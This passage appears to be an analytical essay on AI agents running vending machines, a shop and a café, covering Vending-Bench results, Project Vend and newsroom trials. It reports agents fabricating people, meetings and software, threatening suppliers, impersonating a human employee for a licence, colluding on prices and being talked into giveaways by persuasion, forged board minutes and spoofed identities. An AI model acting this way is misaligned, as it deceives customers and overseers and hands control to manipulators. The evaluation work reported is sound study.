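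| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the human's result, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Every model ended at least one run below the $500 it started with.

The human baseline is a single person who worked for five hours. This person saw the same instructions as the models, knew nothing about the task beforehand, and chose tools and wrote messages through a chat window. They negotiated prices, tried many products to see what sold, and wrote suppliers' addresses in the scratchpad. They didn't notice that sales rise at weekends, a pattern Sonnet identified in its best run. They said they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task, which is plausible but untested.

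The human got through only 67 simulated days in five hours, while the table's other figures imply that an average Sonnet run lasted about 124 days and an average o3-mini run about 107. The human gained roughly $5 per day, Sonnet $14 and o3-mini $4, so Sonnet still leads the human when gains are measured per day, but o3-mini no longer does. This calculation is crude because it divides one average by another. It is also a little unfair to the human, who spent a larger share of a short run getting started. Because the comparison is between one person and five erratic runs, it would be hard to conclude much more than that the best model could beat a beginner but often didn't.

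Net worth also overstated how well some runs went. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In the Sonnet run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it already had plenty in storage. Net worth counted those goods at full wholesale value, so piling up unsold stock did not lower the agent's score.

### How the runs collapsed

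Most of the collapses began with the same small mistake about deliveries. When the agent placed an order, it received an e-mail with an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date it assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to load them. But deliveries could come later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have tried again in the afternoon, but the agents tended to treat the error as a disaster and try to solve it.

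In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that the business was closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day. The agent treated this as theft and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. When the harness prompted it to continue, it wrote that the business was dead and was now a matter for law enforcement. By its own count, it had lost $24, leaving $476, which matches Sonnet's worst score.

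Other models also failed. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing about using its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and sent legal threats with shorter and shorter deadlines, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50.

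A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early and spent hundreds of messages complaining about its situation, then began telling a story about an agent who checks its inbox. While telling it, the model noticed that the delivery e-mail was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

The timing of the deliveries is a quirk of the simulator, and there might have been far fewer collapses if goods had arrived at dawn. The collapse rate therefore doesn't measure how often these models would have failed in a real business. But the weakness the quirk exposed is more general, because any job eventually produces a confusing error, and these agents rarely recovered from one.

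### Whether memory was to blame

Language models often get worse as their input grows, but Backlund and Petersson concluded that this can't fully explain why the agents collapsed. They compared the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Sonnet's window filled on day 51 on average, and its sales continued until day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, more than three weeks before its window was full.

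The conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81, but even a correlation that high wouldn't prove that full windows cause collapse. A model that sends more messages per simulated day both fills its window and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days, so both dates come early for the same reason. The individual dates are more informative. Sonnet's input stopped growing on day 51, seven weeks before it failed, so that growth can't easily explain the failure.

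Forgetting could still explain it. Once the window is full, every new message pushes out an old one, and the agent may lose track of an order or a supplier's address. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, though they should have done better if forgetting were the cause. But this test used one weak model with five runs per setting, and the results varied so much between runs that more runs might change the ordering.

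### The second version

Vending-Bench 2 fixes several of these weaknesses. A run now lasts a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt first. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The old limit was 2,000 messages, so an agent that checked its stock several times a day got fewer days of trading than one that checked less often, which reduced its earnings.

The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. Stock doesn't count, and the instructions tell the agent this. This removes the reward for hoarding but makes the last few weeks slightly unrealistic. The best plan is then to stop buying and let the machine run empty, which a shopkeeper who wanted to stay in business wouldn't do.

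Andon Labs based the cheating suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands on what it learned from operating real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or offer one deal and then switch to a worse one, and even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can. A trusted supplier may also go out of business. To offset these difficulties, the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders.

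An agent can fail under these conditions without a meltdown, as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it paid one supplier before it had the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6.

With bargaining now hard in its own right, the benchmark has moved from a test of coherence towards a test of business skill.

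### The leaderboard

The latest standings date from 15 November 2026 and come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with $16,484.21, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,514.70, and Claude Fable 5.2 is in 12th place. The table adds some of the other models from Andon Labs' leaderboard of 23 September and from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published a day later. It leaves out at least five models that rank above Fable 5.2.

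| Model | Mean final balance | Date of source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 15 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 23 September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 24 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 23 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | 23 September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 24 September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15 November |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | 23 September |
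| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 24 September |

Many of these rankings mean little. For example, Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the margin of error on each average is several times that. Each average comes from five or six runs, and more runs would be expensive because a single simulated year costs about $810 in fees with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

The overall rise in balances is much clearer than the ranking of individual models. The top balance doubled in the nine months after February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led with about $8,000. But newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, without the decline that was typical in 2025, and find goods at good prices.

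These balances are harder to judge in absolute terms. Gemini 4 Carbon made roughly a quarter of the $63,000 that Epoch AI cites for a strong human strategy, but the $63,000 is only an estimate. The $844 that a beginner made in 2025 can't replace that estimate, because the beginner faced friendlier suppliers and ran the business for 67 days.

### Competing machines

An agent in Vending-Bench 2 has the location to itself. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines in the same place, so each agent's sales also depend on what the others charge. The agents may trade or make deals, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance.

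Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a series of games from the summer of 2026 in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran neighbouring machines on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents e-mailed each other under human names. They knew the others were AIs but not which models. They could also complain to the management, which accepted all complaints but never acted on them.

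An agent with rivals has to predict what they will do, and it can no longer set a good price in spring and keep it. It also earns less. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Opus 5.5 earned about 12% less than it had alone, while the other two earned around a quarter less. Opus 5.5 finished behind Grok 4.7 when each played alone and ahead of it in the Arena, but an average lead of $164 over four games is too small to favor either model.

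Arena balances are also hard to compare across series. An agent will make less against two aggressive discounters than against two competitors that are reluctant to cut prices, so its score depends partly on its competitors. E-mail between competitors also made price-fixing possible, and a balance raised by collusion is a doubtful measure of business skill.

### Where the simulation breaks

The formula for customers leaves out most of what makes real customers difficult. In the first version, as Backlund and Petersson describe it, the formula calculates each day's sales without regard to earlier days. Nobody stays away on Tuesday because the machine was empty on Monday, or because a price doubled overnight, and no regular has a favourite drink. An agent could treat its buyers in ways that would ruin a real machine's reputation without affecting the next day's sales.

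Competition can make simulated customers even less realistic. In one Arena game, GPT-5.6 Sol charged $2.14 for a drink after the agents had agreed on a minimum of $2.15, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. On a real tourist street, most people would buy from the nearer machine and not notice a one-cent difference. If nearly all simulated buyers go to the cheapest machine, the Arena rewards constant undercutting far more than a real location would.

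The formula is also simple enough to solve. If demand follows the straight line in the worked example, the most profitable price is

best price = ½ × [cost + reference × (1 + 1/|elasticity|)]

which gives ½ × [$1.00 + $2.00 × 1.667], or about $2.17. The weather, the weekend and the base sales have all dropped out. They change how many drinks the agent sells but not what it should charge. An agent that estimates two numbers for a product, which it can do by trying a few prices and watching the sales, has solved the pricing of that product for as long as its cost stays the same. A model trained on a similar simulator might arrive with the method already learned. Real demand also moves for reasons that no fixed formula contains, such as a new café next door.

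This has happened in practice. During its runs, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote that it remembered the paper and that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. At many points in the year, it suspected that it was being tested.

Although it knew how the customers worked, it finished 12th. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, paying about 40% more for the same goods. In the invented example, if the drink costs $1.40 instead of $1.00, the daily profit at a price of $2.00 falls from $7.20 to $4.32, and even the ideal price raises it only to about $5.05.

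The score depends heavily on negotiation with simulated suppliers. In the published design, a language model writes their replies. It may give in to arguments that wouldn't persuade a real wholesaler, or refuse a price that a wholesaler would accept to keep the customer. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the $1.00 price. A real sales representative might have done the same, or might have asked for an invoice to check the price.

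A model may also bargain better with some models than with others, in which case the leaderboard partly measures how well two models fit together. The 2025 results offer weak evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that a model has an advantage when it deals with itself. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies and generated the demand figures, yet it finished near the bottom as the operator. But all the agents of that period failed for more basic reasons, which would have hidden a modest advantage. Evaluators could test the idea by rerunning the same agents with a different model writing the suppliers' replies and checking whether the ranking changes.

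## Giving the agent a real vending machine

Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula, so they can't ask for a discount, make up a rule or order something strange. In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same kind of business with real customers in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

### What the agent controlled

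*Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of this first phase, describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Anthropic told it that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit from it, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could sell things other than snacks and drinks.

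Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It needed the notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in the model's context. It also had an e-mail tool, but its messages went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The staff also restocked the shop, and Claudius's instructions set an hourly charge for their physical work.

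The first phase was therefore partly a simulation. The customers were real, but Claudius never had to get an answer from a wholesaler who had never heard of it.

### How it lost money

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month, according to TIME. The steepest drop came from cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal. One employee jokingly asked for a cube, others joined in, and Claudius ordered about 40 and sold most of them at a loss. It had quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost.

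Employees also talked Claudius into discounts, often by arguing that it was unfair for a colleague to have a discount code when they didn't. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

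Claudius also missed chances to make money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have earned $85 before shipping, about two-fifths of what the shop lost that month. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

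Some of its errors were plain inventions. For a while it told customers to send their payments to a Venmo account that didn't exist.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes an invented meeting with that team, at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After explaining this to the staff,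 it went back to normal.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The setup contained some small falsehoods, such as the claim that Claudius was using email when its messages went through Slack. The instructions also gave it a "home office", although they clearly described it as a digital agent.

Claudius did some things well during the month. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted, took up a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders for unusual items, and refused requests for dangerous goods. Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of them.

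### What the formula could not show

The simulation had already shown a few of these problems, including underpricing. In the 2025 paper by Backlund and Petersson, GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 drinks and snacks, compared with 344 for the human, but ended with less money because it charged too little. The agents had also built elaborate stories on top of small mistakes. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine properly, blamed the location for the poor sales, and began looking into permits for a new site. Similarly, in the blazer episode, Claudius kept adding to a false account when someone corrected it.

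The discounts happened only because real customers could argue about prices, which a demand formula can't do. The Irn-Bru offer and the false payment details also came up only because customers could write to the agent. Bargaining with customers cost Claudius money throughout the month, and the first Vending-Bench couldn't measure how well an agent bargains.

Anthropic's account doesn't mention Claudius misreading delivery dates, the error that led to most of the collapses in the simulation. In the office, Claudius could find out what had happened by asking the people who did the restocking.

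The shop's customers were real but not typical. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and they asked for tungsten, which few people buying office snacks want. The $200 loss reflects how the agent handled these customers, and it might have done better with more typical ones.

### Seven machines

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff intervened regularly.

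One agent, running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent misunderstood and offered $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When the customer corrected its arithmetic, it agreed to $50,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. The agent estimated that the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,000 to fill and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

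The agents also made things up to satisfy whoever was asking. When an Andon Labs employee asked GPT-5 how it was placing orders on Amazon, it described a program that filled the shopping cart for a person to approve. It had no such program, but when questioned further, it gave the program a name and listed its inputs. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, claimed to have a four-person pricing team and made up four names, even after writing in its reasoning that it shouldn't fabricate real names.

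Some failures came from the harness, which showed the agents a Slack user's name but nothing else to identify the person. This allowed someone to copy an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuade an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person had to approve the final purchase. Human review also stopped an agent from e-mailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who pretended to have a million dollars.

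These checks protected the businesses from some of the agents' worst decisions, so the financial results were better than the agents' judgement alone would have produced. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent about profit could refocus it. A machine would therefore do better with attentive staff or kind customers than without them.

### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported on a second phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic hadn't trained either model specifically to run a shop, but it made many changes to the setup around them.

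Claudius now had software to track customers, suppliers and orders. Its inventory list showed what it had paid for each item. It could compare suppliers and delivery times in a web browser, set itself reminders, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered their goods. A person still checked every purchase.

Anthropic also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before responding to new product requests. In the first phase, it had often immediately offered a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new procedure led to higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises. Anthropic considers it one of the most effective changes.

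A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided whether Claudius could be lenient with customers. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it started. But it approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour Cash. The two agents sometimes talked through the night, and their messages moved from revenue to "eternal transcendence".

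Adding a third agent, Clothius, worked better. It designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Many of the custom goods sold at a decent profit.

The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Claudius was much better at finding goods, pricing them above cost and completing sales to people who dealt with it honestly.

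Claudius was still easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim to speak for a whole department, then announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job of chief executive.

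### How much came from the model

Anthropic's results can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed over the same months. Anthropic kept adjusting the system throughout, and it says the two phases weren't clearly separated.

Several of the changes would probably have helped the old model too. Sonnet 3.7 sold cubes below cost partly because it hadn't looked up the cost, and an inventory list that always shows the purchase price makes that mistake harder. Payment links protect a gullible agent as well as a shrewd one. The Happy Hour also suggests that a newer model wasn't enough, since Sonnet 4 made worse offers there than Sonnet 3.7 had made in the first phase. (This is only an anecdote, from a different customer and a different day.)

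Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, which Anthropic thinks is why it shared so many of Claudius's blind spots. This second copy of the model did little good as a supervisor, while a fixed procedure, which requires no intelligence, helped a lot. This suggests that much of the improvement in everyday trading came from the harness.

Anthropic notes that its employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the fall in discounts may have nothing to do with the model or the harness. The business also had new custom merchandise to sell, and it became much easier to profit from tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

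To separate the effects of the model and the harness, an evaluator would have to test both the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. Each of the four tests would need customers who hadn't already learned how to exploit the agent. If Sonnet 3.7 earned nearly as much as Sonnet 4.5 in the new harness, most of the improvement would be due to the tools and procedures. Testing Sonnet 4.5 in the old harness matters for the study of transfer, because it would show how much better the newer model is at shopkeeping without help designed for shopkeepers.

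### Seventy journalists

As its own staff lost interest, Anthropic looked for new people to attack the system and gave a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the Journal columnist Joanna Stern, describes three weeks of the experiment, starting in mid-November. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached. It had no sensors or locks, so Stern had to load the goods and record what was inside, and Claudius's only information came from her and the checkout screen. Claudius started with $1,000.

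The first version used Sonnet 3.7. While only a few colleagues had access, it was strict and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

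By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation. A person had to approve each purchase in this version, so someone at the newspaper presumably approved the PlayStation, and the agent isn't solely responsible for the loss.

After a week the newsroom switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 by itself. For a time it turned down requests for lower prices and odd products. Long then produced a forged document saying that the company existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff, along with board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales.

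Claudius recognized that the minutes were probably fraudulent and warned Seymour, which told it to demand confirmation from the supposed board members. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the decision, and everything became free again.

The agents correctly suspected fraud but then dropped the suspicion, so better fraud detection alone wouldn't have been enough. They needed limits that persistent argument couldn't change. For example, the checkout could refuse any price below cost, or the harness could accept changes to the business's rules only from a verified account. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversations had filled the model's context, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, also said the model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

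The trial is a very harsh test of ordinary business. Dozens of journalists, who question people for a living, spent working hours trying to exploit a snack machine and faced no penalty for it, a situation most shops never face. The trial is more useful as a worst-case test, which matters because a real business can't choose its customers and one successful trick can wipe out months of small profits. It also doesn't compare the two versions fairly, since the journalists had a week of practice before they used the second one.

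A later trial suggests some progress. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for attendees. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and rushed to order everything the night before, so the supplies arrived barely in time. Vendo had a different job and fewer attackers than the newspaper's machine, so the result doesn't prove that agents in general had become hard to trick.

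### Whether people could do better

At the same conference, Petersson said that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it became a bit boring. A year on, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Lichtenberg's article gives no profit figures to support this and doesn't mention anyone who had tried running the machine.

The improvement is real, and Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) also reports that the vending business became profitable before Andon Labs moved on to a full store. But a profit only shows that the agent did better than break even, and a competent person might earn twice as much from the same fridge.

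Andon Labs' own estimate for Vending-Bench 2 points the other way. It puts a strong human strategy at $63,000, several times what any model had earned by June 2026. Both claims could be true if skill makes less difference with the real machine than in the simulation. An office has a limited number of people who want a drink, so once the popular products are in stock at sensible prices, even an excellent manager may have little left to improve. The $63,000 estimate may also be too high, or Petersson may have been generous.

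A proper comparison would give some machines to agents and others to people with experience in vending. Both would start with the same money, pay the same wholesale prices, and use the same staff for restocking. They would also talk to customers through the same chat, under names that don't reveal who is a person, since an AI shopkeeper may attract extra buyers and pranksters simply because it is an AI. Customers could be told that some of the managers are AIs, but not which ones. Halfway through, the agents and people would swap machines so that a good location didn't decide the result. *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of 20 machines at five types of site with fixed costs, offers similarly equal conditions, but its customers are simulated by a formula.

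The accounts would need to include all the human help the agents receive. In December 2025 Anthropic said that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, partly to get them out of trouble with customers. If a person spends two hours a week checking purchases and reversing bad deals, the pay for those hours is a cost of using the agent, as are the fees for running the model. The human managers' wages are a cost of having people run the business instead.

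The trial would also have to be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine's weekly profit varies with a standard deviation of σ = $100, and that a difference of δ = $20 a week would count as "much better". A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages gives the number of machine-weeks needed for each kind of operator:

16 × (σ / δ)² = 16 × 25 = 400

That makes 800 machine-weeks, which would take the seven machines of August 2025 more than two years. Swapping operators should reduce the number of machine-weeks needed, because differences between locations would largely cancel out.

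Average profit would not capture everything an owner cares about. An agent could match a person's average profit over a year without attacks and still be the worse choice if someone could use one forged document to get it to give away the stock. The comparison should therefore include some deliberate attacks on both the agent and the person, since nobody has tested how long a human shopkeeper would resist the same journalists.

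Petersson limited his claim to Andon Labs' simplest business. He told the conference that the agents do better with simpler operations, and that the store and the café are messier.

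## Giving the agent a store, a café and a radio station

Petersson says Andon Labs moved on from vending machines because running them had become too easy for the agents. The company wanted businesses where more could go wrong.

In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, where the agent had to furnish the premises, hire staff and schedule their shifts, none of which a vending machine requires. Soon afterwards it opened a café in Stockholm, which added permits and food that spoils. *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* quotes the company as wanting to "add European bureaucracy". The company had also been running four internet radio stations, which have no stock and depend on people continuing to listen. It wanted to see whether agents could run a media business, according to RAIN News' *Four AI radio stations demonstrate potential and peril*.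 It told the agents to make money in all three kinds of business, as it had with the vending machines.

### What Luna controls

The shop, Andon Market, is at 2102 Union Street in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of the city. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna has internet access, e-mail, a phone line and a view through the shop's security cameras. Luna had no instructions about the design, according to dev.ua's *AI opened a store for $100,000, then panicked*. It chose the stock (books, candles, prints and games), set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It found painters on Yelp, directed them by phone, paid them and left a review.

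Moneywise quotes Petersson as saying that, apart from signing the lease, Andon Labs left Luna "full autonomy", but adds that the company's staff still approve significant purchases. The Ukrainian site bzh.life, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, writes that the company also obtained the permits and that its staff handle personnel matters, such as paying a worker whose shift Luna has cancelled. Luna is therefore more like a shop manager with back-office support from an employer than an independent owner.

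The store agent bought too many candles early on, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests. The vending agents made similar mistakes. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) describes an agent that carries out retail tasks quickly but struggles with judgement and context.

The staffing mistakes were new. De Boer reports in *An AI Bot Is Actually Running a Retail Store in San Francisco* that Luna hired two people within hours but forgot to schedule anyone for the second day. It also scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend hours, and changed the schedule after the team discussed it. A shop can't open without staff, whereas a vending machine with one empty slot can still sell its other products.

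### The store's accounts

At the end of June, Petersson showed the store's figures for 4 March to 22 June 2026:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17,194 |
| Number of sales | 512 |
| Token cost (fees for running the model) | $15,744 |
| Bank balance, from about $100,000 | $66,612 |

The average sale was $33.58, and the model's fees came to $30.75 per sale. That left $2.83 to cover the goods, the rent and two full-time workers. The fees wouldn't grow in proportion to sales, because many of Luna's tasks as manager take the same effort however many people come in.

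The bank balance is a weaker measure of Luna's performance. According to Petersson's slide, the larger drop was due to rent, which has nothing to do with the model. Three or four months' rent would account for $22,500 to $30,000 of the total $33,388 fall.

The balance also seems to leave something out. Given the revenue, the account must have paid out about $50,600. After rent and the model's fees, only $4,800 to $12,300 would remain for wages, decorating and all the stock. This is implausibly little for two full-time workers in San Francisco, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the costs from another account. (The sum would change if Luna borrowed money, as Mediafax's *Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin* reports.)

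Luna estimated monthly operating costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, according to Observer, and calculated that the store needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. That is roughly $14,300 spread over a month, so it is correct only if the $14,300 already includes the cost of the goods. If it doesn't, and the goods cost half their sale price, the store would need about $950 a day.

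By mid-August the balance was $61,186, only $5,426 less than on 22 June. That fall is smaller than one month's rent, so trade may have improved, or the rent for those weeks may not have left the account yet. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), from September, relays an account by SFGate, whose reporter found no customers in the store, though one visit is weak evidence.

### A dismissal under forgotten rules

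In July, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, TIME, 2026) presented the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. In the conversation logs, the dismissal looks less like the agent's own decision.

Months earlier, Andon Labs had asked Luna whether the store had basic rules for employees. It had none, so Luna immediately wrote a full handbook, which then dropped out of its context. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action. Luna even told employees not to worry if they were late, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*.

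Eventually someone at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own policies. According to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, Luna then reread the handbook and recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that several in-person conversations about the lateness had already taken place, and asked Luna to "think about if this is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after that message, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson conceded that the question was leading.

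Left alone, Luna tolerated the lateness for months. With its own rules in front of it, it proposed a warning, and it proposed dismissal only after a person hinted at the answer. The case is much better evidence of poor memory than of harshness. A better harness might fix the memory problem, for instance by showing Luna the handbook whenever it deals with attendance, but its readiness to follow a hint could be harder to fix.

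Petersson thought that a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner, and Felix Carson, who still works at the store, agreed. Petersson also said that Luna's management had contributed to the store's losses. Its contribution was probably small. If the worker was 20 minutes late each time (an invented figure), the 17 late arrivals add up to less than six hours' pay. The cost would be higher if the shop stayed shut while customers waited outside.

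Andon Labs wrote that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time and that "most models would have done the same". Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna started with, but the company is the better source on this. One dismissal by one model can't support the company's claim about other models.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). In Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a visitor found that it looks like any other coffee shop from the outside, with avocado toast and cardamom buns on the menu. An agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed the café. Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

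Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread. But when Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because it thought officials would give a human priority.

Buying food was harder. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of these purchases and of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed them to customers. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

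Andon Labs blames the excess orders on memory, telling Newser that Mona forgets an old order once it has left the context. This could explain repeat orders, but it doesn't explain the eggs, because Mona could have asked the baristas what was in the kitchen before ordering anything.

### A boom that faded

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, one of the first reports on the café's trade, put sales at 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in the first two weeks. By the time sales had passed $5,700, less than $5,000 of the original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah.

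Andon Labs replaced Gemini in June and published the results about a month later. In roughly two months, Gemini had spent $15,000 with suppliers and brought in $9,000, a loss of $6,000 before fixed costs. The full loss was presumably larger, since a café also has to pay rent.

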